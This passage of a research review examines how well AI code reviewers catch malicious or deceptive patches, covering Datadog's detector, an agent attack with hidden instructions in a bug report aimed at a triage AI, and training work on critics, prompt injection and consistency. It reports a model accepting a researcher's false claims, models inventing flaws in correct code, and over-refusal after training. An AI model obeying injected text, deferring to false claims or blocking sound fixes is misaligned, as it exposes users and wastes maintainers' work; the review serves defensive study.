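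The drop from 17 to zero is too large to be chance, so the second stage helped on these diffs, but its true error rate may still be above zero. By a common rule of thumb, if a reviewer makes no errors on n cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/n. Doutre and colleagues don't report how many of the 690 diffs were benign. If nearly all of them were, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or more than 40 false alarms a week. If only half were, it could be 0.9%. Showing that the rate is below 0.03% would take about 10,000 benign pull requests without a false alarm, roughly a week of Datadog's traffic.

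The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble future ones and were not used to tune the system. Datadog calls the sample representative, but it regularly adds new false alarms and new kinds of attack to its data and uses them to improve the system. This is a sensible way to build a detector, but it can make test results overstate performance on new cases. The missing count of malicious diffs also matters, because one miss would mean a recall of 95% with 20 malicious diffs and 99% with 100.

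#### The attack of February 2026

On February 27, 2026, BewAIre caught a real attack by hackerbot-claw, an account that claimed to be an AI agent. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the account opened two malicious pull requests, 18 minutes apart, in one of Datadog's public repositories, and that BewAIre flagged both. Over four days, the account opened 16 pull requests across nine repositories belonging to six organizations.

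The detector's verdicts were correct, but they didn't stop the attack. One of the repository's automated scripts handled the names of changed files unsafely, which let the attacker run code as soon as a pull request opened. The first attempt ran 17 seconds after the pull request opened and failed. BewAIre's alert came 16 seconds later. The second attempt succeeded, and the agent pushed a harmless commit to a new branch. Datadog's other protections kept the agent from changing the main branch or any release labels, and the agent found no important secrets to steal.

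A recall score would count both pull requests as caught, even though the second could do damage without being merged. The attack is also weak evidence of how BewAIre handles subtler patches, because the malicious command was visible in the diff and the account was only a week old.

### The cost of doubting a sound fix

Wrongly blocking a security fix leaves users exposed, so a project should care about the reviewer's false positive rate on sound security fixes in particular, even if its rate on ordinary patches is low.

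Checkmarx's *Unearned Confidence* gives the example of a company researcher who asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether an official fix for OpenEMR, a medical records program, was sufficient. The original flaw let users upload dangerous files. Claude said the fix was insufficient because the program's real safeguard was optional. But it underestimated that safeguard, which allows only file types on an approved list, and overlooked that OpenEMR turns it on by default. Checkmarx accepts that reasonable people could disagree about a safeguard that an administrator can turn off.

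The researcher then asked about the fix for another flaw in OpenEMR, and Claude said an attacker could easily get around it. This time, one of the two methods it suggested worked. A project that ignored Claude after its first mistake would have missed a real gap in an official fix.

Whether Claude stuck to its judgment was no better a guide to its accuracy than how confident it sounded. It corrected itself when the researcher pointed out what it had overlooked in the first fix. But when the researcher falsely said that neither method worked against the second fix, Claude gave a convincing explanation of why they had failed. It accepted what the researcher said both times, though it was right to do so only the first time.

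Checkmarx sells security tools that compete with AI reviewers, and it chose the two fixes, so they can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen. They still illustrate how a mistake can waste developers' time on strengthening code that is already secure and researchers' time on attacks that don't work.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists common reasons models give for rejecting correct code. The models invent requirements, imagine runtime errors, insist on handling edge cases that nobody asked for, or treat slow code as wrong. A maintainer can dismiss an invented requirement quickly by checking the specification, but may have to run the program to rule out an imagined error.

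A false alarm does more harm if someone acts on it. Farrag ran the fixes that models proposed after rejecting correct programs. Excluding the programs that had real defects, 35 of 121 proposed fixes failed the tests or didn't run. A project that automatically applies its reviewer's suggestions could therefore turn a false alarm into a real bug.

### Self-serving changes have no public test

No public test appears to measure how well AI reviewers handle self-serving changes. The bad patches in SEVRA-BENCH and MALPR-BENCH contain flaws in program code. Some of MALPR-BENCH's flaws involve missing permission checks, but those give power to the program's users, not to the person who submitted the patch. The simulations by Lynch and colleagues measured whether AI agents make unauthorized changes, not whether a reviewer catches them.

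Datadog's private test set comes closer. Lamb and colleagues say it includes simulated attacks that quietly expand permissions or alter automated checks, but they don't report separate results for these attacks.

In the one real attempt on record, hackerbot-claw filed a bug report in another Datadog repository about two hours after its first pull request. The report contained hidden instructions meant to make the AI that sorts such reports add the attacker to the list of code owners. According to Hamsen and colleagues, the AI, a version of Claude, ignored them. The edit would have given the attacker no authority anyway, because the name it used didn't belong to a valid account. The attempt tested whether a model would obey a stranger's instructions, which is an easier decision than whether to approve a plausible request for access.

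Recall and false positive rates are also hard to apply to such requests, because someone must label each patch as bad or sound. For example, Jia Tan's request for fuzzing reports and Eduard Zingerman's would need opposite labels, though both came from people with recognised roles in their projects.

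## Training AI reviewers to question what they are told

Training a reviewer raises the same labelling problem as testing one, because both require a way to tell good answers from bad ones. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common.

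No public study appears to have trained a reviewer on self-serving changes or on patches with deceptive descriptions. But researchers have trained related skills, such as finding flaws in code, ignoring misleading context and refusing instructions from unauthorized people.

### Critics trained on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in short programs that ChatGPT had written. They explained each bug as if they had caught it in review, and were asked to check that an existing critic missed it at least one time in three. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions served as CriticGPT's reward.

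The contractors knew where the planted bug was, so they could tell whether a critique had found it or only sounded good. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, although the human critics had typically spent about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did, but fewer than ChatGPT.

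OpenAI also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem and a person checked it, the critique led to a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second person gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor because the 24% covers only answers in which it had flagged a problem.

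CriticGPT couldn't learn to doubt an author's explanation, because the researchers kept only the code from each answer and discarded the text around it.

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could plant more natural bugs than contractors do. Later researchers have used bugs planted by models to train models for code repair rather than code review. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model both plants and fixes the bugs. When given simple instructions, it planted superficial one-line bugs and learned little from them. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports that planted bugs can become less realistic when unit tests provide the only reward, and uses reference bugs to counter this. Flaws planted to train a reviewer could have the same problem.

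### The reviewer that OpenAI deployed

OpenAI later trained a reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say they gave up some recall for better precision, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want comments that score highly on this formula:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

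Suppose a bug would take ten hours to deal with later, checking a comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 14% chance of being right. For a flaw that would take 100 hours to deal with, a 1.5% chance is enough. By this calculation, a reviewer should report a possible vulnerability on weaker evidence than an ordinary bug.

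Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 reviewed code better when it had access to the whole repository and could run code, and that dedicated training improved the results further, though they don't describe the training reward in detail. Once the reviewer was in use, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. That rate is a reasonable measure of quality when the author wants to find bugs, but someone submitting a malicious patch could dismiss a correct comment about the flaw.

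Favouring precision makes more sense for a reviewer that only comments than for one whose approval counts. OpenAI itself warns teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### Reinforcement learning for finding vulnerabilities

Published security fixes are a ready source of labeled training data, since each one provides a vulnerable version of the code and a patched one. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 15,600 such samples in C and C++ and compared four rewards.

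The simplest reward depended only on whether the model correctly called the code vulnerable or safe, and it left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. The next reward required the model to name the right type of vulnerability. That is much harder than calling code safe, so the model learned to call nearly everything safe. Two rewards that relied on a second model as a judge worked better. For one, the judge decided whether the explanation matched the real cause of the flaw, and for the other, the judge used a checklist written for each sample.

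The table shows how the final model, trained with the checklist reward, did on pairs of vulnerable and patched code.

| Model | Right about both versions | Missed the known flaw and cleared the patched code | Reported the known flaw in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 7.5% | 87.6% | 1.2% |
| After supervised training | 15.0% | 79.7% | 2.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 21.1% | 68.9% | 4.9% |
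| DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model without this training | 22.5% | 72.0% | 3.6% |

In the remaining pairs, the model got both versions wrong. Training raised the share of vulnerable samples in which the model found the known flaw from 9% to 26% (the sum of the first and last columns). It also raised the share of patched samples in which the model wrongly reported that flaw from 5% to 10% (the sum of the last column and the remaining pairs). These figures imply that d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes vulnerable samples from patched ones, rose from about 0.3 to 0.6, so training did more than make the model readier to object, though it was still a weak detector.

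Li and colleagues may also have undercounted false alarms. When the model reported a different flaw in patched code, they counted the answer as correct because they couldn't rule out that the flaw was real. The results therefore don't show how often the model invents new flaws.

Rewarding verdicts alone is risky because models are often right by luck. In a sample of Qwen3-4B's answers, the model correctly called 138 pieces of code vulnerable but named a matching type of flaw in only 16. In nine of those 16, its explanation had nothing to do with the real flaw. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond True or False* that 30.3% of models' correct verdicts rested on invented or faulty reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to tie each reasoning step to what the program does, which raised a combined precision and recall score for reasoning by 13.3% on average.

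*VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) used supervised training instead, partly because a model rewarded only for its verdicts can learn shortcuts. The researchers collected reasoning from two larger models, removed examples that led to wrong answers, and trained a small model to imitate the rest. An agent built around this model found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five popular projects.

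What the larger model sees before it writes the example reasoning also matters. Li and colleagues tried showing it the vulnerability's description, the commit message and the fix, and the small model then learned to cite vulnerabilities that weren't in the code it was reading. The small model scored about three times as high when it learned from explanations that the larger model wrote without seeing them.

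### Learning to check a claim

Better vulnerability detection probably helps, but it addresses only part of the problem. Melo and colleagues concluded that reviewers in SEVRA-BENCH failed mainly because they accepted unverified explanations of why a change was safe, not simply because they missed the vulnerability. Li and colleagues removed comments from their training code so the comments wouldn't give away the answer, which meant their model was not trained on misleading ones.

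The closest published work on checking claims is probably *CRJudgeBench* (2026), which describes Sentinel, an agent trained to judge whether a code review comment is trustworthy. Sentinel checks the comment's technical claims against the repository before giving a verdict. During training, a teacher with extra information suggests better steps, such as reading the patch before concluding that the code mentioned in a comment doesn't exist.

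Sentinel verifies claims made by reviewers, not submitters. Review comments usually point out problems, and Liu and Gao found that models already tend to verify warnings more readily than assurances. A model that is good at verifying review comments might therefore still fail to question a submitter's assurance that a deleted check was redundant.

### Consistency training

Another approach is to train a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains misleading context. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In output training, the model answers a plain question, then learns to give that same answer when the question comes with a misleading cue. In activation training, the model learns to keep its internal activations on the misleading prompt close to those on the plain one. Neither version requires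 people to write example answers.

One test measured sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Output training raised the rate at which Gemma 3 27B avoided sycophancy from 67.8% to 79.5%, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved less, from 86.0% to 89.2%.

The second test used jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so the model will answer it. The model also received harmless requests that look harmful, to check whether it had started refusing too often. These were the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two of the test sets.

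| Training | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Output training | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation training | 52.2% | 95.2% |

Output training stopped nearly all the attacks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. Activation training had much less effect on both attacks and refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training would reduce needless refusals. They chose harmless test requests that look harmful, so the refusal rate for ordinary users would be much lower.

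None of these tests involved code, and a patch's description, unlike a user's guess in a quiz, is often relevant. Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. Claude Code, for example, rejected the DNS rebinding patch only when it could read the false description, so training it to match the verdict it gave without the description would have taught it to approve the patch. The researchers acknowledge that this method can make a model consistently unsafe, and that a model might learn to ignore too much.

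The method seems better suited to cues that should rarely affect a verdict on code, such as an unverified claim that a senior engineer wrote it.

### Refusing an instruction and doubting a statement

AI companies also train models to treat some text as data, so that instructions hidden in a web page or a pull request have no authority. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-5-Mini. The model learned to give OpenAI's instructions the highest priority, followed by the application developer's, the user's, and finally any that appear in tool output.

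Each training task starts with a simple rule from a trusted source, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacking model then writes a less trusted message to make the model being trained break the rule, and revises the message after each failed attempt. A short program checks whether the model being trained kept the rule, and the result determines the reward.

After training, average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Guo and colleagues' main tests didn't include code review.

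Training a model to rank conflicting instructions should help when a pull request contains hidden commands, but the ranking doesn't determine which factual claims are true. A false statement can mislead a reviewer without telling it to do anything. Suppose a project asks its reviewer to approve only safe changes, and a pull request's description falsely says that another file already performs the deleted check. If the reviewer believes this, it can follow the project's instruction and still approve the patch.

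OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. It says that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so filtering them out amounts to "detecting a lie or misinformation," often without the necessary context. One such attack, an email that falsely told an assistant it was authorized to share employee data, worked in half of the tests. OpenAI therefore also limits the harm a deceived agent can do, for example by asking the user to confirm before the agent sends information to a third party.

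### Rewarding objections without rewarding needless ones

If training rewards a reviewer only for catching flaws, the reviewer can score well by objecting to every patch. But rewarding it for agreeing with past approvals would teach it to repeat their mistakes. More than 60 of the University of Minnesota group's patches to Linux passed review and turned out to be wrong, so a model rewarded for matching the kernel maintainers' past decisions would learn to approve similar patches.

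None of the studies here trained a reviewer on past approvals, but research on persuasion suggests what might happen. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only to resist wrong arguments largely lost the ability to accept correct ones, while models trained only to accept correct arguments generally became worse at resisting wrong ones. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy.

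Other studies report similar problems with one-sided rewards. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that critics became too cautious or too aggressive when their reward depended only on whether another model's revised answers improved. It therefore trained critics first to tell right answers from wrong ones, then to give useful advice without losing that ability. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports that rewarding a debugging model only for passing unit tests teaches it to invent bugs in correct code. Adding a reward for the precision and recall of the edits kept the pass rate about the same and made the model less likely to break code that someone had already fixed.

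*ReCrit* (2026) gives exact weights for a related task, in which a model answers a science question and then reconsiders its answer.

| First answer | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Suppose changing a wrong answer always corrects it and changing a right one always makes it wrong. With these weights, the model earns more reward on average by changing its answer only if the answer has less than about a 41% chance of being right. If changing a wrong answer corrects it only half the time, the threshold falls to about 26%. With only the first reward in the table, the model would earn more on average by changing every answer. The weights were chosen for science questions, so they don't show what the balance should be for security patches.

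CriticGPT's developers could adjust the balance between thoroughness and false claims after training. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each problem it listed. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques but also more false claims. They didn't know which bonus size was best for their purpose.

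Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. After training, the model's score on similar requests rose from 0.79 to 1.00, while its score on a separate test of needless refusals was almost unchanged, going from 0.91 to 0.90. Its answers to ordinary questions became slightly less appealing, and their win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

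How many false alarms are acceptable also depends on how people will use the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the automated checks that score code during training than from the reviewer that developers see. They warn that using one model for both jobs could make it bad at both.

### What the training left out

The table lists how close each main approach came to testing a reviewer on deceptive security patches.

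| Approach | Security patches | Deceptive descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT (McAleese and colleagues) | No, short programs with bugs, some of them security flaws | No |
| OpenAI's code reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues) | No separate results | No results reported |
| Reinforcement learning for vulnerabilities (Li and colleagues) | Code from before and after real fixes, but not pull requests | No |
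| Consistency training (Irpan and colleagues) | No | Wrong suggestions from users and disguised requests, but no patches |
| Ranking instructions by source (Guo and colleagues) | None in the main tests | Conflicting instructions, but no false claims about patches |

None of these studies reports a test on self-serving changes. Most of their training signals come from something a person or program can check, such as a planted bug, a known vulnerability or a broken rule. When a patch requests access, the code may contain nothing comparable to check. Consistency training could even make reviewers worse at judging such requests if it taught them to ignore who is asking.
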